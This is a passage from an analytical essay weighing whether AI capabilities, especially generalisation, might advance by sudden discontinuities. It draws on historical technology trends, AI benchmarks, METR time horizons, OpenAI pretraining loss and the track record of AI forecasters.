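| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
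| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
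| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives figures that show roughly where the nuclear estimate comes from. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Reaching that level from twice the power of TNT would have taken another 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old rate. If power had instead grown linearly, it would have taken about three million years.

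Grace lists several possible causes. Nuclear weapons used a form of energy nobody had used before, they needed a minimum mass of material to work, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on developing them. By the time physicists realised that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending huge sums on them. This last cause is the closest precedent for Byrnes's prediction that someone will find a new learning method when the data centres that could run it already exist.

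Most of the other events resemble it much less. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed a ship that size was worth building. It ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

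These examples fit a broader pattern. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came close to measuring what a product was for, such as how much cotton a gin could clean, and they had two discontinuities between them. The ability to generalise seems closer to an agent's purpose than to a single feature, which makes a jump less likely, although six trends is a very small sample.

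### Progress hidden behind a threshold

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped ahead of its trend with the first non-stop flight, even though aeroplanes had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liner reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed showed up in the record all at once.

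Generalisation could matter for AI agents in the way that range mattered for aeroplanes. An agent's other strengths would all start to count once it generalised well enough to do a whole job alone, as in AI Impacts' argument about uneven skills. However, the jump in 1919 was in the speed of crossing an ocean, not in the speed of aeroplanes, and pilots had already found plenty of uses for shorter flights. A similar threshold in AI would bring jumps in particular jobs at different times, unless those jobs all required the same level of generalisation.

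### How far to trust the survey

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar technologies. It could also have missed some jumps, because it examined only parts of certain trends. Many of the sources are unreliable, and Grace used her own judgement to decide which discontinuities were robust. She would be surprised if better data added more than three events to the list of ten, or removed more than three. The events also aren't a varied sample, since four of the ten are for the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

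The choice of curve also matters in real cases. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that reflects this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend rather than 400 years.

The survey also gives two base rates for large robust discontinuities. The average trend had one about once in a thousand years, which makes the chance in any decade around 1%, but they accounted for about 14% of the average trend's progress. Both figures can be true because the jumps are rare but large. For example, if a measure rises by one unit a year for 86 years and by 14 units in one other year, that one jump accounts for 14% of its progress.

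The right starting probability depends on the question. If the question is whether a given measure will jump in the next ten years, 1% is better. If we are confident that the human generalisation gap will eventually close, and the question is whether it will close in one step, a figure nearer 14% is better. Both are probably too high for a typical technology, but a jump would not be absurd at either figure. A jump on one AI benchmark is weak evidence because there are so many benchmarks. If 100 independent measures each jumped once per thousand years on average, we would expect about one large jump every decade.

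Jumps also tended to come with faster progress afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but from 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the jump may matter less than the faster progress that follows it.

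Some celebrated inventions caused no jump. Penicillin, for example, didn't cause a discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, because deaths were already falling fast and the previous treatment also worked, though it was terrible to take.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts included two AI trends in its survey, and neither had a discontinuity equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. One was the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best chess program. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year from the mid-1980s, then by about 300 points at once. AI Impacts first put this jump at a little over five years of progress and dated it to 2007. Grace puts it at four years and dates it to 2008, and says it stands out only because the rest of the trend is smooth.

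A change in measurement partly caused the jump. The chess program Rybka was already top of the list at the end of 2007, running on a single-core processor. A year later a new version was top, but on a faster processor with four cores. Some of the improvement therefore came from several years of hardware progress that reached the list all at once, much as progress in flying speed reached the transatlantic record.

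The other trend was in image recognition. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, this fall of 9.4 points would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. If errors had instead been falling by a constant percentage each year, it was about four years ahead.

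Two years of contest results make a very weak trend, so these sizes are rough. Researchers had used networks similar to AlexNet to read handwriting since the late 1980s. These networks worked much better once there were a million labelled photographs to train them on and graphics processors that were fast enough. After AlexNet, the error rate kept falling by about five percentage points a year, twice as fast as before, which looks like Grace's pattern on a small scale.

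### Go and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a stronger candidate for a jump. It learned first from human games and then through RL by playing against itself. In DeepMind's tests, the best earlier program was rated about 1,930, and AlphaGo running on a single machine about 2,890. A lead of 960 points means the stronger program should win more than 99% of games.

The size of this jump depends on how fast Go programs had been improving, and ratings from different sources are hard to combine. The lead was worth almost ten years of progress if programs had been gaining 100 points a year, but less than five if they had been gaining 200. AlphaGo also had far more computing power, with eight graphics processors on its single machine, while its rivals ran on ordinary processors. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts regarded Go as a particularly important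 case to check after adjusting for hardware, but Go isn't among the survey's 38 trends. The jump may also have been partly due to the cause Christiano gave, the arrival of a large, well-funded team in a field of small ones.

AlphaZero (2017) is more relevant to generalisation. It used one RL algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, or one year of ordinary progress in computer chess.

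AI Impacts says it has heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with the same system, but hasn't investigated it. It asks whether anyone had been trying to improve that ability. Some researchers had been, and they had held contests for general game-playing programs since 2005, but these programs were much weaker than specialised ones. AlphaZero probably was a large jump on a measure such as the number of major board games that one algorithm could master from the rules alone.

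Even so, the algorithm became more general while the trained networks stayed specialised. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess couldn't play Go. AlphaZero also needed tens of millions of games against itself to master chess, so it did little to narrow the human generalisation gap. It does show that a single simple method can suddenly replace a lot of specialised work, which is one thing Byrnes expects. But all three games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and the method didn't carry over easily to tasks that lack them.

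### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, surprised many people because it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. It had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, but its design was nearly the same. OpenAI also trained smaller versions, so researchers can see which abilities jumped as the model grew.

GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic jumped as the model got larger. The version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, and the full model got 80%. But average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size, and pretraining loss stayed close to the curve OpenAI had fitted to smaller models.

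In 2025, Shah and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI progress and found the same pattern more widely. Performance on single tasks sometimes jumps, but general capability tends not to. Sudden gains on separate tasks average out, but discovering a missing core ability would raise the average too, so the average is still a fair test of the sudden view.

But smooth progress with size doesn't guarantee smooth progress over time. If a developer suddenly spends 100 times as much on training, its next model can be far ahead of the last one and still fit the curve. Shah and colleagues' assumption covers only gradual increases in computing power and research effort.

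### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. OpenAI had used RL to train it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 12%.

ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's reasoning tests, shows how much the size of such a jump depends on which systems the trend includes. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 o3, the successor to o1, scored 76%. At the earlier rate of 5 points in four years, the next 71 points would have taken about 57 years, so this was a substantial discontinuity on a test of generalisation. But the scores of programs built for the ARC contest had risen from about 20% in 2020 to 55% by November 2024,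 and o3 was only a little over two years ahead of that trend. Neither figure is exact, because the contest programs solved a slightly different set of puzzles and o3 had been trained on the public ones.

The first trend shows a sudden gain for general-purpose language models, which had hardly improved on these puzzles for years. The second shows that people could already get much of that performance in another way. The language models' score of 5% after four years was also so close to zero that their past trend gives little basis for predicting later scores.

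A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a single score, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible. Researchers can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if nobody tested both on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. On this index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out about a year earlier. This jump would be a ten-year discontinuity only if the index had previously been rising by just two points or so a year.

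It was rising several times faster than that. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the pseudonymous AI commentator nostalgebraist describes the change as a doubling of the slope in mid-to-late 2024, with a roughly constant rate before and after. When a slope doubles, each year adds one extra year of progress at the old rate, so a ten-year lead over the old trend would take ten years to build up.

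Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that three of the four measures it examined sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. All three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where developers can use RL because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, didn't speed up. Epoch suggests this could be because developers hadn't aimed RL at such tasks, but it had only about a year of earlier results, too few to detect a modest change. If Epoch's explanation is right, models improved faster where they got more practice, and the speed-up is poor evidence that they became better at generalising.

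### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

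The rise from one hour to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings. In its first analysis, METR found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the rise would have taken 33 months, but it took 20, so models were about 13 months ahead of the old trend by November 2026. Many models contributed to that lead, so it is a steeper trend rather than a discontinuity.

The largest single step on record was probably smaller than it looks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That step was about six months ahead of the trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from no jump to one about two years ahead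 of the trend.

The estimate was so uncertain because the tests had become too easy. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. It added longer tasks early in 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended work. The one-hour and 27-hour figures therefore come from different sets of tasks. If the new tasks are harder or easier than old ones of the same length, the horizon shifts even if the models don't change, as happened with the new chess computers.

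*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors of a plausible size could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, who finish faster, but this has not been tested.

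In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Below and above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model whose skill improved at a constant rate would therefore go quickly from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one, then take much longer to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could produce a false jump in the early part of the record. It can't explain the speed-up since March 2025, because the horizon was already past that range by then.

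The ten-year standard doesn't suit a field that moves this fast. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress is 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion. If one model had a one-hour horizon, the next would need a horizon of more than a million years of work to qualify. No result on this measure could count as a substantial discontinuity, so the absence of one is no evidence against the sudden view. A more useful standard would be a jump of one year's progress at the current rate, or a tenfold increase from one model to the next. No step in METR's record clearly meets it.

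Progress has also been uneven across kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam adds that the time horizon OpenAI measures on its own research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. We would expect these results if the time horizon mostly tracks skills that models have practised.

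### Pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, so a lower number is better.

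Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Up to February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year. After that, the loss fell 7.1 times as fast, by 0.156 a year, and the probability rose by about 17% a year.

At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By November 2026, OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. If the new slope continued, the lead would pass ten years in October 2027. That lead would have built up over several models, so it would reflect a change of slope rather than a single large jump, but the change is far sharper than those in the ECI or the time horizon.

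The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier slope was so shallow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time, with much more computing power. If we spread the total fall in loss since the start of 2024 evenly, it comes to about 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the old rate rather than seven.

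This explanation is plausible and doesn't require any fundamental discovery. It resembles chess and transatlantic flight, where progress accumulated out of sight and then appeared in the record all at once. But an idea that made pretraining work again after two years of failure could equally be a last correction like the one in the comparison with ciphers. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell which.

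Some of the break could also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and says its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

Even if the break is real, it doesn't show that models now learn more from the same experience, because the loss would also fall if OpenAI used more text and computing power. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That graph would come closer to measuring sample efficiency, and a sudden drop on it would be much better evidence for the sudden view than a drop over time.

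### Whether general capability followed

Two broad indices of general ability, the ECI and METR's own MCI, did not break from their trends when the loss did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. This suggests that better prediction did not bring a jump in general ability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they make use of writing many tokens. Log-perplexity measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at prediction without improving as much on long problems.

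METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a graph of the progress of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI, which sped up to about twice its earlier rate. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up is also visible in the ordinary ECI, beginning in late 2025.

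According to nostalgebraist, the two apparent speed-ups in AI progress happened at individual companies, not across the industry. On this reading, OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train reasoning models with RL on a large scale, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later, possibly for the same reason. Each company in turn became the leader. If this is right, one new way of using RL lastingly increased each developer's rate of progress, much like the change after AlexNet, and automated research isn't needed to explain the second speed-up. The data are too sparse to confirm this.

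They may even be too sparse to distinguish a steeper slope from a jump. METR had argued against the explanation that there was a jump but no acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version fitted the data quite well, with a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump would come from training a bigger model, while the steeper slope could come from faster research. Later models should help to separate the two effects, because a jump by itself leaves new models a fixed distance above the old trend, while a steeper slope takes them further above it each year.

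## Whether a jump would be foreseen

People can see some jumps coming. When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, it put the record for bridge spans more than a century ahead of its trend, but people in New York had been able to watch its construction for four years.

Smooth growth can also surprise people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only about $19 billion. The companies earned this money month by month from many customers, so revenue could far exceed the forecast without a jump.

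### The forecasting record

Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, ran a contest for professional forecasters and reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's spring 2026 results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table gives some of these groups' forecasts and three from the survey of 421 people.

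| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity contests) by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
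| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% chance | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The MATH forecast was the worst of these. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% on the day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have made the forecast look much better. Steinhardt then registered his own predictions for the following year and assessed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). This time the MATH result fell close to the middle of his range. Forecasters can apparently adjust to a faster pace of progress once they have seen it.

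The IMO result matters to the debate about sudden progress because Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on it. In early 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. The outcome therefore favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is fairly weak evidence. The scores also rose steadily once AI systems became competitive. Google DeepMind's best result was 28 points out of 42 in 2024, when its system had much more time than the contestants, and 35 in 2025. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several systems scored 42 in 2026.

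The Millennium Prize forecast is harder to judge, since an event with a 60% chance is more likely than not to happen. But spread evenly over the years to 2040, 60% is only about 6% a year, so most of the panel must have been surprised that it happened so soon. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

The people who made forecasts for 2025 predicted benchmark scores much more accurately. They followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Some had also seen the results of OpenAI's o3, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

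### When people expected too much

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a program that reads one hospital's scans well may do worse on another's.

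Carmakers made a similar mistake. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the venture developing the technology. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, so the forecast was wrong mainly about timing. Murphy's panel expects them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on one benchmark, which tests whether a program can still recognise pictures after someone has altered them slightly to mislead it. Like driving and radiology, this requires a system to cope with cases unlike the ones it practised on. The forecasters most underestimated progress on tests with clear answers that developers could prepare for. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that people have been too pessimistic about AI in general and somewhat too optimistic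 about how well it generalises.

Some specialists have also expected too much from RL. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing good arguments that a large increase in RL training would bring very fast progress in 2025. By August, this might have meant models that succeeded half the time on eight-hour software tasks. Instead, progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

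*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence, also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%.

Forecasters look too cautious or too bold depending partly on whose forecasts we count. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects "the loudest public predictions", had marked four of its five settled forecasts as missed by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.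 Progress that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

### Possible warning signs

Researchers could watch for a jump in generalisation by giving each new model tests in subjects that its developers haven't trained it on. If successive models scored 10%, 20% and 35%, generalisation would be improving gradually. The tests have to be new each time. In January 2023 Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that ChatGPT couldn't work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster. A later model that answers correctly may reason better, or may have read about his example.

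Testers could also track how quickly a model learns, which is the most direct measure of the human generalisation gap. Suppose one model needs 20,000 practice exercises to master an invented programming language, the next needs 5,000, and the one after that 1,250. All three may end with the same score, so final scores alone could miss this progress. At this rate, a model three generations later would need only about 20 exercises, as few as an experienced programmer might.

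Neither kind of test would give advance warning if the argument for a sudden jump were right. If incomplete general learners achieve little, scores in new subjects would stay low and the number of exercises would stay in the thousands until someone found the missing idea. After that, the tests would detect the jump only if the testers had access to the new system.

Small experiments might give better warning. Developers already use results from small models to predict how a large one will perform, but these predictions only work within a single method and can't show that someone will invent another. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like learner needs very little computing power, an early version might learn unfamiliar games within minutes on a single graphics card. That would be a striking sign, though he expects few people to be watching for it. If the learner really behaved like a cipher,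 even this sign would be missing.

Measurements of a network's internals can change before its performance does, as they did with grokking, but researchers have to know what to look for. These measurements would be most useful if general ability developed inside an existing language model, which Ruthenis considers possible. If general ability required a new algorithm, researchers would have no network to examine until someone had written that algorithm.

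Shah and colleagues' safety plan for Google DeepMind depends on some advance warning of new abilities, because they propose to test their methods as models improve and to prepare only for those that might appear over the next few increases in scale.

### Why outsiders may be surprised first

The first nuclear weapons astonished the public in August 1945, but the physicists who built them had been working towards them for years. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Silence is a weaker sign in AI, because companies routinely keep their methods from competitors. Sutskever's refusal to discuss his ideas about generalisation, for instance, would make commercial sense whether or not the ideas worked.

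AI developers can test a model months before they release it, and they know which methods produced it. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish the faster fall in its pretraining loss until about nine months after the change began. Outsiders following the broad public indices would have seen no sign of it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published the same month, also gave outsiders news that many employees must already have known. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The details most useful for predicting a jump are likely to be the ones a company most wants to hide.

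Employees can be surprised too. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. A missing idea that looked worthless until it was complete would surprise even its discoverers, though they would find out before anyone else.

Public tests also become less informative once models get nearly full marks, as METR found with its original tasks. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

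In a November 2026 METR update, Kinniment and colleagues state that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Some of this research, such as designing new AI evaluations, has no answer that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but two verbal grades can't show whether it came as a jump or a steady rise. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

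Even with precise scores, it may be unclear how large an improvement was. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. A rise from 40% to 60% could therefore be a bigger or smaller advance than a rise from 60% to 80% on the same benchmark.

### What repeated underestimates show

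Someone who has underestimated AI several times should raise their short-term forecasts for similar tests and assign more probability to high results. These errors don't show that AI is advancing in jumps, because steady growth can also produce them. Suppose a measure starts at 100 and grows by 30% a year, but each year a forecaster expects it to rise only 10% from its latest value. The forecasts for the next three years are 110, 143 and 186, and the results are 130, 169 and 220, so each forecast is about 15% too low. An underestimate suggests a jump only if the result is also far above what a reasonable range of smooth trends would allow.

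Many of the misses also have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Language models got better at step-by-step reasoning, which raised their scores on MATH, the IMO and other tests of knowledge and reasoning. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have got several questions wrong.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In early 2026 Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but a month later she considered this much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although it came from a different set of tasks.

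In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about things that change slowly or events that were unlikely. Extending a trend is a good starting point for most forecasts, but it can never predict a departure from the trend, so its success on those questions is weak evidence about the chance of a rare jump.

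Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Someone who correctly predicted the IMO gold medal may deserve more trust when forecasting next year's benchmarks, but that success gives little reason to trust their forecast of when a general learning algorithm will be discovered.
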